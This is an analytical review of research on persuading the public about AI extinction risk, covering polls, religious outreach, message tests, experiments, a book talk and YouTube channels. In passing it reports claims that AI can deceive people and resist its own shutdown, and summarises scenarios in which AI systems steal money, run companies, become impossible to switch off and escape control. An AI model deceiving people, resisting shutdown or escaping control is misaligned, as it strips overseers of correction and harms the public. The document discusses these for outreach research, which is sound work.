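The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives as its main result that 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this down into 30 per cent who said never and 34 per cent who said only after confirmation that it was safe. (The institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73 per cent.

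Respondents read a description of superhuman AI before they answered. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the description covered scientific discoveries, better shipping logistics and the ability to "outmaneuver human organizations". It also mentioned enormous benefits, extreme risks, and the view of many researchers that such AI could follow within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts. Some explanation was unavoidable, since few people have a ready opinion about superintelligence. But the 64 per cent who wanted caution had just read this short briefing, and nobody measured what respondents would have said without it.

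Tegmark summed up the poll by saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 per cent wanted it developed "as quickly as possible", and he counted everyone else as opposed to a race, including roughly 11 per cent who would leave development to normal business processes, another 16 per cent whom the pollsters called "ambiguous", and the undecided.

The pollsters also reported that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 per cent said superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once it is confirmed safe, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Believing those two things is a reason to be cautious, so part of the link between knowledge and caution comes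 from the pollsters' choice of questions.

### Whether the messenger matters

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which people get the same warning about AI from different messengers. So it isn't known whether Bannon's name persuades conservatives, or whether Prince Harry's persuades any group. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to read the 2025 statement with the names of scientists, pastors, conservative broadcasters or actors, or with no names. They would need to report the results separately by party and religion, because the same name could persuade one group and alienate another.

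The available evidence is about whom people say they trust. When Bryson Gillette asked people whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, university AI researchers came first, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. This favours the 2023 approach, although people with low quiz scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

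One in five respondents said they trusted no one about AI. The share was 29 per cent among conservatives and rural people, 31 per cent among Republican women and 35 per cent among people who had never used AI. Beck or an evangelical pastor might reach some of them where a professor couldn't, though some may distrust their pastor on AI too.

In most polls, women worry about AI more than men do, even though the best-known people warning about its risks have been male scientists. This is evidence against a simple version of the theory that people worry less when those who warn them are unlike them. Women might worry even more, though, if they heard the warning from other women.

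### Evangelical leaders and the Future of Life Institute

Unlike film stars, religious leaders speak to the same people every week. In *Traditional Religions on AI Futures*, the Future of Life Institute says that religions have unmatched reach and experience in organising communities. It also complains that the people who decide the future of AI hold "extremely unrepresentative beliefs", in that they reject the idea of god or think humans can create one.

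The institute has invited grant proposals for educating religious groups and for grassroots outreach, with early results expected within a year. One project it supports will test discussion guides, short videos and reading lists in churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, according to AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*. The partner organisation argues that religious leaders bring "the trust of millions" to the subject, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*. That may be true, but neither group seems to have published anything on what congregations learned or did. The project also covers how AI affects ethics and daily life, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, so much of the material may have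 little to do with superintelligence.

Religious concern isn't always independent of this outreach. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026) calls religions "resilient institutions that have for so long cultivated wisdom about what is ethical", and the same phrase appears on the Future of Life Institute's religions page. The two texts evidently have a common origin, so counting them separately would count the same source twice.

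The two evangelical leaders gave their reasons in the launch release. Moore favoured tools that cure diseases, and called creating superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim wanted to use AI to relieve suffering and warned against a rush to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Both focused on loss of control, unlike Gordon-Levitt. Neither mentioned God or scripture, and apart from the word "immoral", a secular campaigner could have written either comment. The institute chose these brief remarks for a press release, so they are weak evidence of what either man tells a congregation.

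### Leo XIV

The Catholic Church took up the subject largely on its own. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on AI. The Boston Pilot's *Old and new* quotes it as saying that AI is "a tool, not a person" and can perform tasks without being able to think. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had written about the first industrial revolution, and that AI was part of another one. Leo had already made AI one of his main subjects when Tegmark and a colleague joined AI talks at the Vatican that September.

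On 25 May 2026 Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) reports that he called for people to "disarm AI", meaning to free it from military and economic competition and keep it from "dominating humanity". He warned that a few rich and influential groups could use it to steer economies and elections. The Boston Pilot's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* quotes him as saying that adopting AI more slowly can be "responsible care for the human family". He also called for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

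In practice this comes close to what the 2025 signatories, including Benanti, wanted, but the pope's reasons are different. According to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*, he wrote that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", and that they have no body, feel no joy or pain and lack a moral conscience. The specialists fear that machines will become more capable than people even without a conscience.

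The two views are compatible. Cakirtekin (2026) reports in *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence* that Leo accepted that machines often surpass people in speed and computing power, and insisted that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". But a Catholic who hears mainly that AI doesn't understand anything may conclude that it could never threaten anyone by itself, as participants in the FrameWorks Institute's research did. A safety campaigner who quotes the pope to a parish should be ready for that conclusion.

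AI companies want religious allies too. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical. He admitted that commercial and political pressures on AI developers can conflict with doing the right thing, and asked religious communities to help push events in a better direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had described Anthropic as the most assertive of the companies, at least publicly, in courting faith leaders. Brian Boyd, who works with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, told the newspaper that this outreach had "some aspect of PR to it", but that the companies were also belatedly recognising a moral obligation. The Future of Life Institute is seeking the same allies, so a congregation could reasonably ask both the institute and the companies what they hope to gain.

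### Signatures and lasting engagement

The obvious objection to both statements is that signing takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to do more. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and argue that direct warnings about existential risk won't build the civil society movement that regulation needs.

The Future of Life Institute reported that the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, The Guardian and others covered the 2025 statement, and the conservative organisation Turning Point USA wrote about it when it had 29,000 signatures. The institute later listed 134,015. Even if all the signers were American adults, they would make up about one in 2,000 of that population, whereas 64% of the people the institute polled had said they wanted superhuman AI either never or only once it was confirmed safe. Many people who agree with a pollster evidently do not look for a petition and sign it.

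Polls also do not show that either statement changed opinion. In YouGov's series on extinction, concern was no higher in November 2023 than in April of that year, before the first statement. It was 37 per cent in March 2025, according to a YouGov figure that the Future of Life Institute cites, and 45 per cent in April 2026. The October 2025 statement may have contributed to that rise, but so may other events in those thirteen months.

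The statements did affect organisations. MIRI cited the 2023 statement as one reason for turning towards policy and the public, which suggests that common knowledge among experts was worth creating. The Future of Life Institute followed its 2025 statement with a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" in March 2026, and in June its religions team gathered computer scientists and leaders of several faiths in Washington to discuss the encyclical. Also in March, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. The Florida work is the kind of lasting involvement that critics say petitions lack, but it focuses on companion chatbots and the families they affect, with little attention to superintelligence.

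## Message tests: jobs, children and extinction

On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about the risks of AI and asked which were most compelling. The Seismic Foundation ran the test with Blue State, a campaigning agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. The researchers concluded that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". This conclusion matches the advice Seismic drew from its five-country survey.

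### Four messages at a time

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept all 18 to about the same length, so that nobody would favour a message just because it was short. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

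The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages. If they had been asked to rate each message out of ten, many would have given almost everything an eight or a nine. Comparing four messages at a time is also less tiring than ranking all 18.

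Altogether the researchers displayed 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages, counting repeats. Dividing by 18 gives about 3,540 displays of each message. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Here is how that works for three messages, with invented numbers of choices.

| Message | Times shown | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
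|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,239 | 531 | 0.20 |
| B | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 531 | 1,239 | −0.20 |

If everyone chose at random, they would pick each message as most compelling a quarter of the time and as least compelling equally often, so every message would score zero, as message B does. Researchers often use a more elaborate statistical model for the same purpose as this calculation.

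### How the themes ranked

Trippenbach and colleagues weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election, then averaged the scores for each theme. Jobs scored highest, which the researchers attributed partly to inflation and the cost of living. The three messages about children all did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average.

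Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that it did worst "across all demographics". The result for 18 to 24-year-olds fits YouGov's 2023 finding that younger adults were the most concerned about AI ending humanity. But a sample of this size probably contains little more than 100 people in that age group, so the difference between fourth place and fifth could easily be chance.

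Responses to other themes also varied with age. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about jobs and children did especially well among people over 65 who had adult children. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction resonated mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

### What last place means

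Each MaxDiff question asks people to pick the most and least compelling message from a set. Even if all 18 messages had been excellent, some would have scored below zero and one theme would have come last, so the ranking can't show whether a message about extinction works better than saying nothing. A low score also doesn't mean that nobody liked a message. In the invented example, people chose message C 531 times as the most compelling of four. A campaign looking for a small number of committed supporters might do well with a message like that.

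The test also covered far more people than messages. By a rough calculation, chance would seldom move a single message's score by more than about 0.03, so the researchers could measure these 18 messages quite precisely. But they wanted to draw conclusions about whole themes, and had only three examples of each. The message about the therapist lowered the average for mental health, which was about zero without it. With a better third message, mental health would have finished higher, and the same could be true of existential risk.

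Inequality may be another case where the wording mattered. It was one of the weaker themes in the MaxDiff test. But the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* measured American voters' agreement with various statements about AI, and found a different result. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement was that AI was operating "to install a rich and powerful elite". Another possible explanation is that people can agree strongly with a message and still find others more compelling.

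Trippenbach and colleagues say that a message's theme mattered more than its style. But they tested only three messages per theme, so they could hardly separate the effects of theme and style. They acknowledge the small number of messages and recommend testing more.

The test also didn't measure what the researchers wanted to know, which was what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Respondents only had to choose between messages. The researchers' own focus groups give some reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, leads to political action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

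Google searches are better evidence of what people do, because nobody asks them to search. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit that followed. The researchers take this as a sign that stories about present harms create interest in regulation. But they are comparing a death with a public statement. People may simply respond more to events than to warnings, and loss of control had not yet produced a comparable event.

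### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings about extinction might fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to warnings about AI.

In experiments, people greatly underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about this bias. For example, if you put one grain on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that, the last square alone needs 2⁶³ grains, or about nine million million million. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could speed up in this way, and a realistic forecast might strike people as absurd.

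This could well explain why people think the danger is far off. It explains the ranking less convincingly, because a sudden loss of millions of jobs would depend on the same rapid progress. People who can't imagine that progress should find warnings about jobs less compelling too.

The idea about personal connection comes from memory research. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this to persuasion. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most adults have had a job and many have raised a child, so they can relate messages about jobs and children to their own lives.

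This fits the success of the messages about jobs, but other results fit it less well. People without children ranked messages about children second, so a theme can be compelling to people it doesn't directly affect. Clearer Thinking also found that people were more concerned about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. When asked about their own lives, 36 per cent chose one of the two lowest levels of concern and 35 per cent chose one of the two highest.

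Fear of death is the most dramatic explanation, but the MaxDiff results don't support it well. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten death on a huge scale, yet messages about them did better than those on inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues say nuclear war is different because people have seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in the 1980s, many still remembered the bombing of European cities. That may explain why nuclear war feels real to people, but not why the thought of death would put them off messages about extinction and not those about weapons of mass destruction. The news story that led people to search Google was also about a death.

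### Reminders of death in the laboratory

The explanation about death relies on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding more tightly to their existing beliefs and culture. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people who hear that AI could kill everyone will defend what they already believe and dismiss the warning.

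*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard experiment. Some people write about their own death, while others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short distraction task, they all rate essays that praise or criticise their country. If the theory is right, the people who wrote about death should favour the patriotic essays more strongly. Treger and colleagues tried several times to reproduce effects of this kind and failed.

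Larger attempts have failed as well. For *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants repeated a classic experiment from 1994 to test whether a replication is more likely to succeed if the original researchers help. They couldn't answer that question because they didn't find the effect with or without help. The version published in 2022 put the average effect at 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, and an earlier review of the published studies had estimated this one at 0.82.

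A study can fail to find an effect simply because its data are too weak to show it. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) therefore compared how well the data fitted a mortality salience effect and no effect, under various rules about which participants to include. Most comparisons favoured no effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. *Are we truly special and unique?* reports another, in Spain, and concludes from a reanalysis of earlier studies that those studies may have overestimated the effect.

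One part of the theory has held up better. Researchers at 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and found that reminders of death do bring death-related thoughts to mind (Rife, 2025, *Registered Replication Report*). The effect was strongest when they measured it immediately after the reminder. But briefly thinking about death is very different from rejecting a warning. The dispute isn't over, since a long-standing critic of the theory says his own laboratory has found the disputed effect more than a dozen times.

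Terror management theory is too shaky to support Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message of existential risk. Even if reminders of death do make people more patriotic, as the theory predicts, that wouldn't show that they make people dismiss a warning about AI.

### The distraction hypothesis

Other critics think warnings about extinction hold people's attention too well. In 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily M. Bender argued in Scientific American that people should focus on the real harm AI does and ignore the "end-of-humanity hype". They also complained that companies do or fund too much AI research, and called much of it junk science.

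Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three online experiments with separate samples, totaling 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw headlines about the benefits of AI. The fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

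People then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophe and present harms, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious each would be. The table compares people who saw the headlines about catastrophe with people who saw none.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
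| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
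| Seriousness of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Seriousness of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold, three or four would look true by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers applied a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests.

A change of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step and the rest not moving. That is a modest but real effect for five headlines. It is also evidence that people don't automatically dismiss warnings about extinction, at least within a few minutes of reading them.

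Only one result in the table supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would be less serious. The larger third study didn't find this. All the other changes in ratings of present harms were upwards, though most were small or uncertain. People also thought present harms were much more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. "The public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or,'" Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

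The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the finding further, treating the experiments as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". But participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate both highly. Distraction is a bigger problem when something is limited, such as a parliamentary committee's time for hearings. A politician could care as much about biased software as before and still use that time to discuss extinction instead.

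*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, also makes this point. It says Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from AI's present harms, but don't show how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

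*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, addresses this wider version and finds it largely unsupported. Attention to present harms has not fallen as talk of extinction has spread, and in some cases it has grown. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT, and attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

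### Wilson's pilot

Headlines leave out the reasoning behind the warning. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested whether a short explanation would persuade people. He had found it hard to convince friends and relatives, who often told him that people always fear new technology and nothing terrible happens, or that a machine has no desires and so has no reason to misbehave. He suspected they were more unfamiliar with the argument than opposed to it.

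He recruited 20 friends and relatives and paid 80 other Americans through a survey website, at a total cost of $125.71. Each person read one of four texts. One described how many experts were worried. Another explained that AI systems may take their goals too literally and seek power to achieve them. A third asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell honest candidates from schemers. The last was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

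People read a text, then said whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Reading the text and answering the questions took about three minutes on average. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for less concerned or supportive to 3 for much more concerned or supportive.

| Text | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
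| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes goals literally | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| The eight-year-old heir | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 2.04 |

After the reading, 79 per cent said they were at least slightly more concerned and 81 per cent said they were more supportive of regulation. Wilson calls it a definitive finding that such texts can change people's concern. But his study had no control group, and he didn't measure anyone's views before the reading. Instead, he asked people to judge whether their views had changed, just after they had read a text that was obviously meant to change them. People tend to be polite in this situation, especially if they know the researcher. The answer options were also unbalanced, with three degrees of "more" and only one of "less".

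Wilson is more careful about the differences between the texts, which he says could be due to chance. About 25 people read each text, so each reader accounted for about four percentage points of its result. But he misreads the effect size he reports for concern, a Cohen's f of 0.228, as showing that the texts had a moderate impact on readers. In this kind of analysis, Cohen's f measures how much the results for the four texts differed from one another, and he couldn't confirm that they did.

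The loss-of-control story is still worth another test. It starts in ordinary workplaces, where an executive's email assistant sends a legal threat by mistake and an AI system alters a cancer team's data. Later, AI systems steal money, run companies and become impossible to switch off. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction does badly because it is abstract, while jobs and children are concrete. But how concrete a warning is also depends on how it is told. If the story's lead held up in a larger sample, it would suggest that campaigners can make loss of control concrete too.

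Hou and colleagues (2026) provide somewhat better evidence, because they questioned the 97 people assigned to read about catastrophic risk both before and after they read the articles. Of the answers that bear on distraction, these readers' views on whether AI would match or replace human workers hardly changed. The data were about seven times more likely if the articles had no effect on those views than if they had one. But the questions didn't ask how worried people were about losing work. And although the assignment was random, Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers, so the experiment doesn't show what effect articles about jobs would have had.

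### Attention and persuasion

People cared more about present harms than about extinction, both when they had to choose between messages (the MaxDiff test) and when they could rate each danger as highly as they liked (Hoes and Gilardi's experiments). This gives campaigners some reason to talk about jobs or children when they have only ten seconds of a stranger's attention.

MaxDiff tests which messages people prefer, so it doesn't show that messages about jobs and children change anyone's mind. Headlines about extinction did change opinion, and Hoes and Gilardi found that they didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. Dropping extinction from a longer conversation just because it came last in a forced choice would be a mistake. All these researchers measured opinions in a single sitting, so we don't know how long the effect of the extinction headlines lasts. They also offer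 little evidence that any theme leads people to contact a politician.

Campaigners can also combine several themes, starting with the most familiar. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to AI systems that escape their makers' control, and then to future catastrophes.

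## A book and online video for general audiences

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth, so nobody should build one.

According to Transformer, leading figures at MIRI spent decades treating public persuasion as a distraction. They changed course partly because people outside the field were more receptive to the argument than they had expected. Soares was still touring with the book in spring 2026. By then he had also spoken at a protest, and he and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders.

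### How the book simplifies the argument

The book uses little of the specialists' vocabulary. It argues roughly that engineers grow a modern AI system rather than write it line by line. They adjust an enormous collection of numbers until the output improves, and nobody fully understands the result. A system grown this way can end up with aims that nobody chose. If it is also far cleverer than people, the book argues, it will use the world's energy and materials for those aims, and people will die as a side effect. The argument doesn't require the machine to hate anyone, so it avoids the mistake that Piper and others blamed on films.

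Yudkowsky and Soares also use parables. In one, intelligent birdlike creatures on another planet care deeply about how many stones are in a nest. Some numbers seem correct to them and others wrong, and the correct ones happen to be primes. The birds find this obvious, but a human reader can see that a creature could be brilliant and care nothing about stones. The birds stand for humans, who value kindness and human life because of a history that machines don't share, yet tend to assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would value them too.

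The parable is a good reply to someone who says a truly clever AI would know better than to kill people. But like the chimpanzee comparison, it can't show how likely a machine trained on human writing is to end up caring about the wrong things.

The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, which can require only several thousand sales in a week. Reviewers disagreed sharply about it, and its parables irritated some of them.

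The title states the book's conclusion in six words, and critics worry that it frightens people or makes the authors look like cranks. The MaxDiff test gives this worry some support, since the messages about extinction came last. But people who dislike a message may still remember it, and nobody seems to have tested the same book under a milder title. A softer title would also have invited the suspicion skluug described, that the speaker is hiding what he thinks. Some admirers complained instead that other safety advocates had wasted the title's impact by surrounding it with caveats.

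A more serious charge is that such language encourages violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, and that an OpenAI executive blamed incendiary talk from "doomers". Transformer replies that if dire warnings reliably radicalised people, decades of them about the climate would have led to more violence than they have. Posts about a book can't show that it caused an attack. The climate comparison is also imperfect, since few climate campaigners say that everyone will die if a particular company succeeds.

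### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at a Harvard Science Book Talk. He summarised the case for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared anonymous polls of the audience from before and after the event, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

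About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 who completed both polls. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent. They also said how confident they were and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction. After the event, they reported how much they had heard about the argument before that day.

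| Heard about the argument before | People | Estimate went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing before. The totals imply that this person's estimate went up too.

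Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change. Those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, so the median can jump 20 points when only a few people change their answers. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, which fits Wilson's suspicion that unfamiliarity was a bigger obstacle than disagreement. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as Kestin's point that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values. But only two experts lowered their estimates, so there may be no pattern to explain.

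The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the pattern. People rated their earlier knowledge after an hour of discussion, and those whose views had just changed may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

This audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 57 per cent put the risk at 40 per cent or higher, and 93 per cent agreed with the 2023 sentence, whereas Rethink Priorities had estimated that 59 per cent of Americans did. Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the argument. The attendees were willing to spend a Wednesday evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their reactions are a poor guide to how people put off by the title would react.

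The study also had no control group and, as in Wilson's pilot, people may have felt they ought to report more worry, even though the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and if some of them left because the talk failed to convince them, the results overstate its effect. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but a sympathetic crowd can also make people more confident.

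### What a minute of attention costs

A successful online video about AI safety can reach millions of people. Robert Miles has been explaining the subject on YouTube for about ten years, and Rational Animations explains the arguments in cartoons. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Its first long video retold *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and may lose control of the result. By December 2025, that video had 8.9 million views.

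Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare such channels. As Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge, videos are among the most popular projects on Manifund, the funding platform they both work with, so they had an interest in the answer. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

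They divide this by what the videos cost, including the value of unpaid time. The first three inputs are measurements, or estimates where a creator didn't supply data. The other three are judgements:

- **Qa, the audience.** A randomly chosen human counts as 1. An audience consisting only of the American president might count as a billion.
- **Qf, fidelity.** This is how well a minute of the video gets an important message across, compared with an average minute of Miles's videos.
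- **Qm, the message.** This runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means exactly what the person doing the calculation wants said and −1 means the opposite.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles drew 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12 and his message a weight of 1. His fidelity is 1 by definition. Miles then replied with corrections.

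| | First estimate | With Miles's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer minutes | 31.6 million | 143.7 million |
| Cost | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Viewer minutes per dollar | 32 | 479 |
| Combined weight | 12 | 12 |
| Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar | 379 | about 5,750 |

The second column is also imperfect. The $1 million counts $100,000 a year for Miles over ten years, whether or not anyone paid him, while the $300,000 covers only his grants, some of which went to other projects. Most of the extra minutes come from Computerphile, a computer science channel on which he often appears, but the calculation leaves out what Computerphile spent. The estimate changed fifteenfold after one comment from Miles, so it is too rough to settle which of two channels deserves a grant.

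The weights make an even bigger difference. Miles's audience got a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' got 4, because all of the roughly 50 people Abramovitch asked to name AI safety creators thought of Miles first. Three of them also said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This is good evidence that Miles recruits specialists, but someone who wants to reach nurses and bus drivers would value a different audience and might reasonably reverse the weights. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, objected that his clips had a combined weight of 0.1, when by his estimate it should have been 1.

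Abramovitch and Chen say that a good channel produces 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 viewing minutes per dollar for a YouTube advertisement, but the advertising figure is not quality-adjusted. Miles's first estimate is 47 times the advertising figure with its quality weights and about four times without them.

They also subtract a channel's earnings from its costs. They estimate that the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* cost $750,000 and earned $500,000, so they base its score on a net cost of $250,000. If the podcast earned another $240,000, its score would be 25 times as high even if nobody watched an extra minute. Subtracting earnings is reasonable for a donor, because a channel that pays for itself needs no donations, but higher earnings don't make each minute more persuasive.

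### One hour or two minutes

The formula counts a person's hundredth minute of viewing as much as the first. Jeff Kaufman, replying to Abramovitch and Chen on the Effective Altruism Forum, said he would rather 100 million people watched a two-minute introduction than 4 million watched an hour-long one. The formula scores the hour-long introduction higher, because it yields 240 million minutes of viewing rather than 200 million.

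Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone has ever acted because of a one-minute video, whereas podcasts and books do change careers. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI Species channel, pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times more per view for long videos than for short ones. Matt Brooks replied that half-hour videos mostly attract people who are already convinced. He said a short clip may be the only thing a TikTok user ever sees about AI risk, and may lead the app to show that user more on the subject.

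Using the same data, Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36 and AI Species with 35. Miles had 7 and Rational Animations 5. Rational Animations, which had received about $4.4 million, did badly on both measures because its cartoons are so expensive to make.

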